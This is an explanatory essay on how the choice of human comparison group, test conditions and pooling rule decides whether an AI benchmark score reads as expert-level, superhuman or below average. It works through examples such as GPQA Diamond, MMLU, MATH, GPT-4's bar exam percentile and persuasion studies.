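# Human comparison groups in claims that AI is expert-level, superhuman or below average

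## How a human score turns an AI result into a claim

Researchers now call artificial intelligence (AI) systems jagged when they can reach expert-level performance on many challenging tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, by Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), opens by describing the most advanced models this way.

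That description compares the models with experts on the challenging tasks and with most people on the simple ones. A reader can't tell how much of the unevenness comes from the models and how much comes from the change in comparison group.

Other sources change comparison groups in the same way. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, contrasts an AI system's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad with even the best models' trouble reading a clock. The medal compares the system with the contestants, the strongest school-age mathematicians each country can find, while the comparison group for clock reading is described only as "humans". Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026), a Brazilian magazine piece on the Stanford findings, compares AI with specialists on doctoral-level science, but its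 comparison for clock reading is with children, who learn the skill early.

### What the labels compare

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An AI system's score, say 70 percent, doesn't by itself show whether a person would do better or worse, so researchers also give the test to people. The people who take it are the comparison group, and their score is the human baseline. Every claim that an AI system is "human-level", "expert-level", "superhuman" or "below average" compares its score with the baseline from a particular comparison group, even when the person making the claim doesn't name that group.

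"Expert-level" should be the clearest of these labels because it refers to specialists, meaning people with credentials or working experience in the subject. GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, is a common example. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists average about 70 percent on it and leading models score 85 to 88 percent. The models therefore beat the average specialist on these questions, but the scores don't show that they beat the best specialists, or average ones at the rest of a scientist's work.

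In *Jeopardy!* or chess, most people would take "superhuman" to mean better than any human. Yet *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the word, in quotation marks, for models that exceed average human accuracy on a benchmark. That is a much lower bar, because on most tests many of the human test-takers also score above the human average. Some claims don't define the bar. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who promoted the company's new GPT-6.2 Astra as a model that "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Brown may well be right, but the claim doesn't specify the domains or the top humans, so nobody could check it as it stands.

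Claims that AI falls short of ordinary people have the same problem. Stanford's clock figure comes from ClockBench, a test on which the best model read about half of the analog clocks correctly, against 90.1 percent for humans. When Alek Safar launched the test, The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported a human score of 89.1 percent, based on five people. Five people are probably enough to show that adults can read clocks, and a gap of 40 points is too wide for a few unusual volunteers to explain. If the gap were 5 points, five people would be too few to show whether humans did better.

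Calling a task "simple" also implies a comparison with people. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue that people can easily solve the 544 elementary prompts in their benchmark, *Humanity's First Exam*, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models now get 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but their average drops to 85.8 percent when they have to succeed consistently over repeated tries and closely related versions of a prompt. For the best models, then, "fails at simple tasks" now means something closer to "sometimes slips on simple tasks". People slip too, so whether 85.8 percent is low depends on how often they would slip over the same set of tries.

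*Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls "human-level" "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold". In headlines, models surpass people one week and trail them the next. Romero and colleagues trace part of this contradiction to differences between studies in the mix of benchmark tasks and the sample of people used as the reference.

### Champions and vague averages

Some parts of AI research used to be quite strict about which humans they compared a machine with. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, a critique of claims about natural language understanding (NLU), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) recall that IBM tested its chess computer Deep Blue against Garry Kasparov and its quiz system Watson against the *Jeopardy!* champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. These opponents were well known, and a machine that could beat Kasparov could presumably beat nearly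 anyone at chess, so "superhuman" was at least close to its ordinary meaning.

Researchers who built language systems, by contrast, often "naively or vaguely" estimated the human baseline, in the words of Declerck and colleagues, and treated it as an established level to beat. Public leaderboards then listed the human score among the machines' scores. At the time of the critique, the human entry ranked 8th on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, and 30th on SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension test with questions about Wikipedia articles. Taken at face value, the SQuAD2.0 ranking means that 29 systems read Wikipedia better than people do, but the people behind such entries were mostly crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms and had not been chosen for being unusually good readers.

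Comparing a system with a champion gives a clear claim. With a vague average, readers know that the system exceeded a number but not what kind of person the number describes. A champion still isn't automatically the better choice, because one person on one day is a tiny sample, and beating Kasparov shows only by inference how a machine compares with a typical club player.

Declerck and colleagues, who also audited how the benchmark makers had tested people, found no real evidence that the language models of the day had superhuman ability. They added that, without results from properly designed comparisons, nobody could claim that people were still better either, a caveat that later critics sometimes leave out. Today's systems are far stronger than the ones on those leaderboards, but that doesn't make the human scores more reliable.

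### How the people shape a profile

The problem grows when several benchmarks are compared. An AI system's standing in each of several domains makes up its capability profile, which Morris and colleagues call jagged when its highs and lows differ markedly from the human pattern. People are also better at some tasks than others, even when averaged over a large group, so a model with the same highs and lows as people would count as smooth. Morris and colleagues, who also propose an index that reduces the unevenness to one number, call jaggedness an "inherently anthropocentric concept". Because jaggedness depends on a human reference, changing the reference can change the profile's shape.

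A chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) shows how much human reference scores can differ. Half of it covers tests on which AI has passed the expert baseline, including a set of 304 difficult diagnostic cases from a medical journal. An AI system scored 80 to 85.5 percent on these cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20 percent. The physicians were generalists working on extreme cases, and the study did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues. The other half covers tests on which people still do better, including household tasks, where robots succeed 12 percent of the time and the human baseline is 100 percent. Margondai and her colleagues set that baseline without any measurement, because people do such tasks routinely.

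The same chart has one human bar based on 21 doctors working under a handicap and another based on an assumption. Margondai and colleagues disclose this. They discount the medical result, partly because the company behind the system ran the study, and they warn under the chart that scores aren't comparable across rows. Readers who only glance at the chart will compare the rows anyway, because comparing tasks is the main use of a jagged-frontier chart.

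### Three choices behind every human baseline

Anyone who produces a human baseline has to decide who takes the test, under what conditions, and how to combine their scores into one number. An invented example shows how much each decision can change the baseline.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions about household wiring, and an AI system answers 70 of them correctly. The researchers recruit five members of the public and give them half an hour and no reference books. These five people score 50, 55, 60, 65 and 80, for a mean of 62, so the system scores 8 points above the group's average. If the researchers instead recruit five electricians under the same conditions, and they score 76, 80, 84, 88 and 92, the mean is 84 and the system scores below all five.

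A pooling rule turns many people's answers into one human score. For the five members of the public, the researchers used the mean, but they could have used the best attempt, which gives 80, or a majority vote, in which the group's answer to each question is whatever most of the five chose. People tend to make mistakes on different questions, so a vote often beats the average voter. If the vote scored 72 here, the same answer sheets would put the system 8 points ahead of the mean, 2 behind the vote and 10 behind the best attempt.

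Test conditions cover the time, tools, pay, practice and instructions that test-takers get. If the same five people had two hours and a wiring handbook, and each gained 10 points, their mean would rise to 72 and the system would again be slightly below average.

| Who takes the test | Pooling rule | Test conditions | Human baseline | What the system's 70 looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five members of the public | Mean | Half an hour, no books | 62 | Better than the average person |
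| Five members of the public | Majority vote | Half an hour, no books | 72 | Just short of human-level |
| Five members of the public | Best attempt | Half an hour, no books | 80 | Well short of the best person |
| Five members of the public | Mean | Two hours, handbook | 72 | Slightly below average |
| Five electricians | Mean | Half an hour, no books | 84 | Well short of expert-level |

Each of these rows is a valid answer to a slightly different question, and a report that gives only "human: 62" or only "human: 84" doesn't tell the reader which question it chose. The choice also affects the system's profile across subjects. Suppose the same system takes a law exam and scores just below a comparison group of practising lawyers. If the human score for wiring is the public mean, the system is ahead of people in wiring and behind them in law, but if it is the electricians' mean, the system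 is behind in both.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took the test, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them. It also asks for statistics on their performance, and for the time, resources and incentives they had.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a single human baseline for all comparisons. They would test a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school degree. People and systems would get the same instructions, response format and access to tools, and a system's result would be the percentage of the sample it outperforms. "Above the median" would then have a definite meaning, but it would still depend on the choice of sample. This one leaves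 out adults who never finished secondary school, on the ground that real-world tasks draw on abilities that formal education hones. That exclusion is reasonable, but it raises the score a system needs to beat the median.

### What people infer from an uneven profile

Much of this matters beyond tidy reporting because researchers use the profiles as evidence about general intelligence, jobs and risk, as well as to describe systems.

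Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches people across the board, and whether it has arrived can depend on which people it is compared with. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a popular position that a system qualifies if it already writes, codes and analyses better than the average person. Ethan Mollick's post *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, in his newsletter One Useful Thing, sets the bar at most human experts, on most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2, a new model from Anthropic, "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind human capability in some important areas. Someone who uses the average-person bar could agree with all of his observations and still conclude that AGI has arrived. The party making such a claim usually chooses the comparison group, and *Definitional alignment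 before capability alignment* objects that it also chooses the set of tasks.

Morris and colleagues hypothesise that highly jagged systems will tend to complement workers, who keep an advantage wherever the AI is weak, while smoother systems may have little effect on jobs until they become cheap enough to replace people wholesale. Which workers keep an advantage depends on the human group the AI falls below. If it falls below ordinary adults, nearly every worker has an advantage in that area, but if it falls below only specialists, a trainee may have none.

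There is field evidence that the boundary of AI's abilities matters. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* reports a study of highly skilled workers in which AI improved performance by as much as 40 percent on work within its abilities, but performance dropped by an average of 19 percentage points on a task outside them. The study compared workers who had the tool with workers who didn't, so it measured how AI affects skilled people's performance, not how AI scores against them.

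Morris and colleagues argue that an AI system's uneven abilities, or jaggedness, could make it more or less dangerous. A system with superhuman skill in a narrow field and little common sense could cause accidents or be misused. But it might also be less dangerous on its own, because a complicated plan needs competence in many areas at once and people would still have to fill the gaps. Morris and colleagues call for empirical work on how jaggedness relates to real harm. How far a model appears to exceed human ability depends on the comparison group. Most adults can't break into a computer network at all, so a model can outscore the average adult on a hacking test and still be no use to a competent attacker. For cybersecurity, Morris and colleagues would compare the model with expert human coders.

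## Who the humans are: crowdworkers, students, specialists and champions

Choosing "ordinary people" or "experts" as the comparison group settles little until somebody finds actual people, and researchers tend to find the ones who are cheap or close at hand. They hire workers through an online platform, ask students in their own department or, if the budget allows, pay people with doctorates. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that wanted to set AI results beside human ones, gathered 23 published human scores on 17 benchmarks. The people behind those scores range from anonymous crowdworkers to a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Some of the scores that most affect how AI looks are these:

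| Test | Who took it | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects | Crowdworkers without special training | 34.5% |
| MMLU | Nobody; the makers estimated an "expert" score | 89.8% |
| MATH: competition mathematics | One computer science PhD student | 40% |
| MATH | One three-time Olympiad gold medallist | 90% |
| SimpleBench: trick questions about everyday situations | Nine people without special training | 83.7% |
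| VPCT: judging from a drawing where a ball will end up | Three volunteers | 100% |
| OSWorld: tasks on a desktop computer | Computer science students new to the software | 72.4% |
| GPQA Diamond: doctoral-level science | Specialists in the field of the question | 81.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level people from other fields | 21.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Specialists whom OpenAI recruited later | 69.7% |

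### Crowdworkers and the "average human"

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions, many of them practice questions for real exams. The test has two human baselines, 55 percentage points apart. The lower one comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk crowdworkers, who got 34.5 percent right. Each question has four options, so blind guessing gets 25 percent, and someone who knew one answer in eight and guessed the rest would get about 34 percent.

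The average human's score is low partly because the subjects include professional law, college chemistry and clinical medicine, and nobody has studied all of them. Most people would do well in two or three subjects and guess in the others. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, got 43.9 percent, so by this measure a language model was already better than ordinary people in 2020, even though it scored close to chance in several subjects.

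Hendrycks and colleagues calculated the "expert" score of 89.8 percent on MMLU from the accuracy of test-takers at the 95th percentile on the exams behind the questions (about 87 percent for the US medical licensing exams), and made an educated guess where they couldn't find such a figure. The "expert" is therefore a different strong exam candidate in each subject, and a hypothetical one in some subjects. Probably nobody would score 89.8 percent on the whole test. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave MMLU scores of 90.8 percent for o1 and 92.3 percent for its early version, o1-preview. Both are above the expert score, but a gap of one to three points means little when that score is partly guesswork.

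The Policy Lab puts MMLU's crowdworkers in its "Average Human" tier, along with crowdworkers who scored 77 percent on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and others who scored 88.4 percent on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The ScienceQA workers all had at least a high-school education and had passed qualifying questions before they took the test. Tedeschi and colleagues note in their 2023 critique of "superhuman" claims about language understanding that, on one of the SuperGLUE tasks, only workers with at least 65 percent accuracy qualified to continue. Screening like this makes sense because it removes people who click at random, but it also removes honest people who are bad at the task, so the average covers only workers who did well enough to pass.

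Hiring more crowdworkers doesn't show how well careful readers do. ReCoRD, the commonsense reading task in SuperGLUE, used 2,257 crowdworkers, which is plenty for a precise estimate of how well crowdworkers do.

Asking crowdworkers about their own expertise may not help either. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people with language models on deciding whether "they" in a sentence means one person or several. On the Prolific platform, native English speakers who described themselves as experts in English got 68.5 percent right, and those who claimed no expertise got 69.0 percent. Local students who spoke English as a second language but had studied it got 80.8 percent. The paper's explanation is that Prolific's wording for "English language" expertise probably didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. That may be right, but the "expert" label still didn't identify people who were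 better at the task. A model that scored 75 percent would do better than the self-described experts but worse than the students.

Some benchmarks use crowdworkers in place of professionals. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) contains 1,200 workplace dilemmas in hiring, customer support, advertising and finance, such as whether to break company policy to keep a large client. Its human baseline comes from crowdworkers aged 23 or older with work experience, with seven answers to each dilemma. Students, full-time homemakers and anyone who failed the attention checks were excluded. With no added pressure, the crowdworkers chose to break the rule 10.9 percent of the time. When the scenario included a personal benefit, such as a bonus, they did so 20.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 to 4.0 percent for leading models such as GPT-5.

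Kawarada and colleagues concede that finance experts or senior managers who face real consequences may judge differently from the crowdworkers, and they don't claim that AI is less corruptible than professionals. The crowdworkers also knew that no bonus existed. Some may have been more honest about their temptations than a manager would be, and others more careless, but the data can't separate the two.

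### One student, one medallist, three volunteers

The two human scores that people quote for MATH, 40 and 90 percent, each come from one person. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave six university students 20 problems drawn at random from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The students had an hour and did all calculations by hand. They solved 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18 problems, an average of 72 percent. The 8 belongs to a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics, and one of the 18s belongs to an Olympiad medallist who missed two problems through arithmetic errors.

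Twenty problems are also too few to measure one person's ability precisely. By the usual 95 percent margin of error, the student who solved 8 could have a true success rate between about 22 and 61 percent on problems like these, and a student who solved 18 could have one between about 70 and 97 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues fairly described the exercise as "rough but informative". They also wrote that expert performance would in theory be 100 percent, given enough time.

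Scores tend to lose their caveats when others reuse them. In the Policy Lab's table, the PhD student's 40 percent is the "Skilled Generalist" score for MATH level 5, the hardest of the test's five levels, and the medallist's 90 percent is the "Top Performer" score. As the Lab notes in the table, both students worked on problems from all levels, so they would probably have done worse on level 5 alone. The "Skilled Generalist" tier combines this PhD student, who dislikes mathematics, with annotators who had at least a bachelor's degree, passed a qualifying exam and then got 96.8 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. It also includes scientists with doctorates answering questions outside their field and students using unfamiliar software. The Lab says most of its human groups have only two to four data points each.

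By September 2024, o1 was scoring 94.8 percent on MATH, higher than a three-time Olympiad gold medallist. This does not show that o1 was the better mathematician, because the problems are easy for a medallist, whose score mostly reflects how often they make careless errors in an hour of hand calculation.

According to the Policy Lab, nine people without special training averaged 83.7 percent on SimpleBench, three volunteers got everything right on VPCT, and computer science students who didn't know the software completed 72.4 percent of the OSWorld tasks.

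The nine people tested on SimpleBench are a sample with much the same limits as the five behind the clock-reading score. If we assume that individual scores typically vary by 10 points around the mean, nine people can estimate the mean only to within about 8 points either way. A model score of 88 percent would then be too close to the human mean to support a headline that AI had "passed humans" on SimpleBench.

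The perfect human score on VPCT came from three volunteers, which is too few to show that people in general never fail. If a quarter of adults would make at least one mistake on the test, three adults picked at random would still all get perfect scores 42 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). The volunteers weren't a random sample either, since people who volunteer for a puzzle about rolling balls probably like puzzles. Their scores do show that the task is easy for some people, which may be all that the test's makers wanted, but a model that scores 97 percent may well be ahead of most people.

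OSWorld compares AI systems with computer science students who were used to computers but new to the programs in the test. An accountant who uses spreadsheets every day would presumably beat them on the spreadsheet tasks, and many adults would do much worse than the students overall. A system that scores 75 percent has therefore done better than capable newcomers, which is useful for deciding whether to give a task to an AI or a new intern, but much less useful if an experienced employee is available.

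### GPQA Diamond and the questions that survived

The three human baselines for GPQA Diamond cover the same 198 questions, and much of the difference between them comes from how those questions were selected.

GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be "Google-proof", meaning a web search shouldn't be enough to find the answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the benchmark, gives its original human results. Specialists who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65 percent, or 74 percent after allowing for clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34 percent, even though they spent more than half an hour on each question on average and could use the web freely. These results include questions the makers later removed.

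Two specialists and three outsiders tried each question in the GPQA pool. The Diamond subset includes only questions that the specialists got right and most of the outsiders got wrong. The specialists counted as right if both answered correctly, or if one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. GPQA reports that the same specialists' score rose to 81.2 percent on the Diamond questions and the same outsiders' score fell to 21.9 percent.

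The way the questions were filtered limited both scores. A question survived only if at least one of the two specialists answered it correctly, so the specialists' score couldn't fall below 50 percent. At most one of the three outsiders could be right about a surviving question, so their score couldn't rise above 33 percent. The outsiders were scientists with web access, but they scored below the 25 percent expected from blind guessing because the filter had removed every question that two or three of them got right, even by luck. If all three had guessed blindly on every question, they would have scored about 17 percent on the questions that survived.

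Question selection can distort specialists' scores in the same way. Suppose each specialist has an independent 70 percent chance of answering any of 100 questions correctly. Two specialists would then both be right on about 49 of them. If the test keeps only those questions, the two specialists score 100 percent on it, while an equally good third specialist who had no part in the selection would average 70 percent. The first two score higher only because the test was limited to questions they happened to get right.

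Real questions differ in difficulty, so the Diamond filter also removed faulty questions and ones that outsiders could work out, as its makers intended. A new specialist should therefore do somewhat better on Diamond than on the whole pool. PhD experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7 percent on Diamond, according to the Policy Lab's table. That is close to the original specialists' score on the whole pool and 11.5 points below the original specialists' score on Diamond. Selection probably explains a good part of the drop, but perhaps not all of it, since the two groups may have had different amounts of time, pay or subject knowledge.

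In September 2024 OpenAI announced that o1 was the first model to surpass human experts on GPQA Diamond. On a single try, o1 scored 77.3 percent, which was higher than the 69.7 percent scored by the specialists OpenAI recruited but lower than the 81.2 percent scored by the experts in the original study. OpenAI's comparison was better in that its experts hadn't helped to choose the questions. The lead came mostly from physics, where o1 scored 92.8 percent on a single try, against 69.2 in biology and 64.7 in chemistry. OpenAI cautioned that the result didn't make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only more proficient at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* reposted a press report that described o1 more simply as the first large language model to beat PhD-level scholars on the hardest questions.

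All of these human scores are still used. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes Diamond as 198 questions on which PhD experts get 65 percent and skilled non-experts 34 percent, but both figures come from the unfiltered pool. In a later announcement, OpenAI compared GPT-4's 39 percent and GPT-5.2's 92 percent with "the expert baseline of 70%". A reader who saw 65, 70 and 81 percent in three different charts could not tell that they are all presented as the same expert baseline.

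The newest models score above every published average for specialists, so for them it no longer matters which average a chart uses. *GPQA Diamond*, a list by There's AI For That of scores that developers reported for their own models, gives GPT-5.4 Pro 94.4 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 94.2, all from the spring of 2026 or shortly before. These scores are also higher than the 85 to 88 percent that Romero and colleagues cite. The order of the three means nothing, because the gaps between them are smaller than the half point that one question is worth on a 198-question test. Some of the questions probably still contain mistakes, so a model that keeps improving near the top may partly be getting better at guessing what the question writer had in mind.

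The label "PhD-level", which usually goes with these scores, is confusing because the outsiders in the original study also had PhDs or were working on them. Specialists got 81.2 percent and outsiders 21.9 percent on the same questions, and even without the filter the scores were 65 and 34 percent. The label therefore means something like "what a person can often answer about the field of their own PhD", not what anyone with a PhD can answer. The specialists' score also combines different people's answers, since biologists answered the biology questions and physicists the physics questions. A model that scores 94 percent across all three fields has a breadth that no individual in the study had, and comparing it with the specialists doesn't measure that breadth.

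### Two claims that met a second comparison group

Comparing the same AI result with a different group of people can show how much a claim depends on its comparison group. For a well-known claim about law, changing the group made a large difference.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing exam for lawyers in much of the United States, which put it around the 90th percentile. Eric Martínez re-examined the claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), published in *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. A percentile depends on who else sat the exam, and the 90th percentile roughly fits the people who took it in Illinois in February. Many February test-takers failed the main sitting in July, and as a group they score markedly lower than test-takers in general. Many readers took the result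 to mean that GPT-4 was better than nine in ten lawyers, which the percentile doesn't show.

Martínez re-estimated the percentile against other groups, and separately for the essay part of the exam:

| Comparison group | GPT-4 overall | GPT-4 on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | About the 90th percentile | |
| July test-takers | Below the 69th | About the 48th |
| First-time test-takers | About the 62nd | About the 42nd |
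| People who passed | About the 48th | About the 15th |

People who passed go on to become lawyers, so GPT-4's result was popularly read as a comparison with them. Against that group, GPT-4 was about average overall and near the bottom on the essays, the part of the exam that most resembles legal writing. Martínez replicated the multiple-choice result but questioned how the essays had been graded, which leaves even the score of 298 in some doubt.

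GPT-4's pass was still impressive for its time. Newer systems are much stronger, and the case now matters mainly as an example of how the same score can support both "better than nine in ten" and "about average", depending on who else sat the exam. The percentiles against first-time takers and passers are estimates that rest on statistical assumptions, because the examiners don't publish full results for those groups. An error of a few points in any of them wouldn't change the broad pattern.

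Claims about persuasion changed in the same way, but with the opposite outcome. Early experiments mostly compared AI systems with whoever was on the platform. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another participant or GPT-4 online. In debates where GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent and the two sides weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time. A sceptic could reply that ordinary internet users aren't trained to persuade anyone, so beating them is a weak test of persuasive skill.

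Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used a stronger human comparison group in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June preprint that tested AI systems against debate champions and professional canvassers. The AI systems out-persuaded the champions and were nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations. The canvassers are arguably the more telling comparison, because their living depends on getting strangers to give money, which the study measured, while debaters learn to persuade judges who reward structure and rebuttal. The preprint may still turn out to have flaws, but it answers the sceptics' objection about who the humans were.

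The two claims looked about equally good before anyone ran the second comparison. The reference group for GPT-4's bar result sounded more impressive, since everyone in it had a law degree or something close to one.

### Credentials, experience and proven skill

An "expert" can be someone with a credential such as a degree or licence, someone with experience doing the work, or someone with a record of doing the tested task well. These usually go together in everyday life, but often don't in benchmark studies. Most studies select people by credentials or experience because a degree or job history is easy to check.

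*Soohak* (2026), a set of research-level mathematics problems, tested five teams of five people on 79 of them. The best team was made up of mathematics students whose competition results included one Olympiad silver medal. It beat a team of researchers with PhDs in mathematics and computer science, and a team of mathematics students with stronger competition results, including two Olympiad golds and a silver. With only five teams and 79 problems, chance could easily have decided the ranking, and the time limit suited people trained in competitions. Even so, using the PhD team as the expert baseline, which would have been the natural choice, would have set a lower bar than using the best student team. Only one of the AI models, Gemini 3 Pro, solved more problems than the five teams did between them.

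Experienced practitioners can do no better than chance. An A/B test shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and measures which one leads more of them to buy or sign up. Many people design such tests and predict the winners for a living. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) reports on 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience of running A/B tests, who looked at screenshots from 50 real tests and picked the winners. They were right 48.5 percent of the time, while random guessing would average 50 percent. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 24 of the 50 tests.

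The practitioners agreed with one another far more than chance would produce. Their average Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.53 with each other and about 0 with the actual outcomes. Even the answers they felt most sure of were right only 49.3 percent of the time. They seem to have shared beliefs about what makes a good web page, and these beliefs didn't predict what customers did. By Dooskin's calculation, the 15 practitioners provided about as much independent information as two people.

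One reason for caution is that Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells an AI tool for judging A/B tests, and weak human experts make the tool look better. The paper discloses the conflict, and the company says it settled its rules of analysis in advance and has released the raw human responses. It also labels the result exploratory, because 50 tests leave a wide margin of error. An older result cited in the paper points the same way. More than 200 practitioners tried to predict the outcomes of eight real A/B tests, with a prize for getting six right. Nobody won, and the average was 2.3 correct, or about 29 percent, which is roughly chance if each test had three possible outcomes (one version wins, the other wins, or there's no difference).

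If the practitioners really were at chance, "expert-level" performance on this task shows no skill, and a model could exceed it and still be useless. The AI judge in the same paper comes close to this. Across 330 tests it did detectably better than chance, with a kappa of 0.141, but the evidence was inconclusive on the tests with statistically solid outcomes. A press release could defensibly say that the AI outperformed experienced professionals, but the useful comparison is with chance.

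Experts can score low and still have something to offer. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, asked models and human experts to predict the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experts got about 20 percent right and the models 14 to 26 percent, so some models beat the experts on average. The human baseline came from a separate group of experts rather than the question writers, which avoids the most obvious form of the GPQA problem.

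The human experts and the models also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5 percent of the time on the experiments they rated least predictable and about 80 percent of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20 percent whatever rating they gave. Given the experts' overall average, the cases they rated most predictable made up at most about a fifth of the total. But a laboratory deciding which experiments to skip cares mostly about those cases, and there the experts would be far more useful than a model with a better average. The A/B practitioners had no such sense of when they were right. Both groups would count as "human experts" in a chart and both scored poorly, but only the first showed the kind of judgment people usually expect of an expert.

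Researchers who build a benchmark often also serve as its experts by deciding which answers are correct. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can read the description of a research method and find the one missing or ambiguous detail that would stop a competent person from implementing it. Two graduate-level annotators independently labelled all 163 real-world cases and identified the same flaw in 87.7 percent of them. Separately, two machine-learning researchers checked samples of the cases for realism and importance.

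Agreement between two qualified people is decent evidence that the answer key makes sense, but it doesn't measure how well researchers in general would do. The two might both be unusually good, or might share an approach to the material that others in the field don't. Some benchmarks still use this kind of agreement as a human score. In the Policy Lab's table, for example, the human baseline of 79.6 percent on PRBench Finance is the rate at which human experts agreed with one another.

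Ma and colleagues also had people take the test. On a sample of 50 real-world cases, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found the right flaw 40 percent of the time when it didn't also have to classify the flaw, and the human evaluators did substantially better. The paper's main text gives neither the number of evaluators nor their background, and refers to an appendix for the details. Good researchers are good at finding hidden gaps in other people's methods, but credentialed ones may not be, so the evaluators' track record at this would be more useful to readers than their degrees.

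## How many people's answers become one human score

Finding the right evaluators still leaves a pile of individual answers, and a claim about AI needs a single number. The pooling rule can move a human baseline by 40 points with the same people and the same test. Most published human scores use the mean, a majority vote or the best attempt, as in the wiring example, or one of two other rules. The best attempt can come from whoever did best over the whole test, or from the best person on each task separately. The other two rules are these:

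- Under an "at least two people" rule, humans get credit for a task if two or more members of the group solved it.
- A joint total credits humans with every problem that anyone, or any team, solved.

Suppose a test has 100 yes/no tasks and each person has a 60 percent chance of getting any task right, independently of everyone else. The mean score is 60 percent. A majority vote of five people is right whenever at least three of them are, so it scores 68 percent. If humans instead get credit whenever at least two of ten people are right, the human baseline rises to 99.8 percent, because the chance that nobody or only one person gets a task right is about 0.2 percent. An AI system that scores 80 percent on this test is well above the average person but well below the ten-person baseline.

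These numbers hold only if people's errors are independent, but in practice people tend to fail the same tasks. In the middle column below, the average is still 60 percent, but half the tasks are easy, with a 95 percent chance of success, and half are hard, with a 25 percent chance. In the last column, everyone fails the same 40 tasks.

| Pooling rule | Independent errors | Half easy, half hard | Identical errors |
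|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Majority vote of five | 68% | 55% | 60% |
| Best of ten people over the whole test | About 67% | About 65% | 60% |
| At least two of ten solved the task | 99.8% | 88% | 60% |
| Anyone out of ten solved the task | 99.99% | 97% | 60% |

If everyone makes the same mistakes, a second person's answers add nothing to the first's, so the pooling rule doesn't matter. Voting helps only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. On hard tasks, it lowers a 25 percent chance of a correct answer to 10 percent, so with a mixture of easy and hard tasks, the vote does worse than the average voter. The A/B-test practitioners in Dooskin's study had both problems, and voting didn't lift them above chance.

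Older language tests commonly use a majority vote as the human score. In the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's table, the human scores for HellaSwag (95.6 percent) and WinoGrande (94 percent), two tests of everyday common sense, are majority votes among crowdworkers, with five voters per question on HellaSwag. The human score for PIQA, a test of practical physical knowledge, is 94.9 percent, from a majority vote among only the top annotators. A model that scores 93 percent on any of these tests is below the majority vote but may still do better than most of the individual voters.

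### ARC-AGI-1: 64, 77 and 98 percent

ARC-AGI is a series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. The puzzles need no specialised knowledge, and Chollet meant them to be easy for people and hard for AI, so human scores on them appear in many arguments that AI lacks something ordinary people have.

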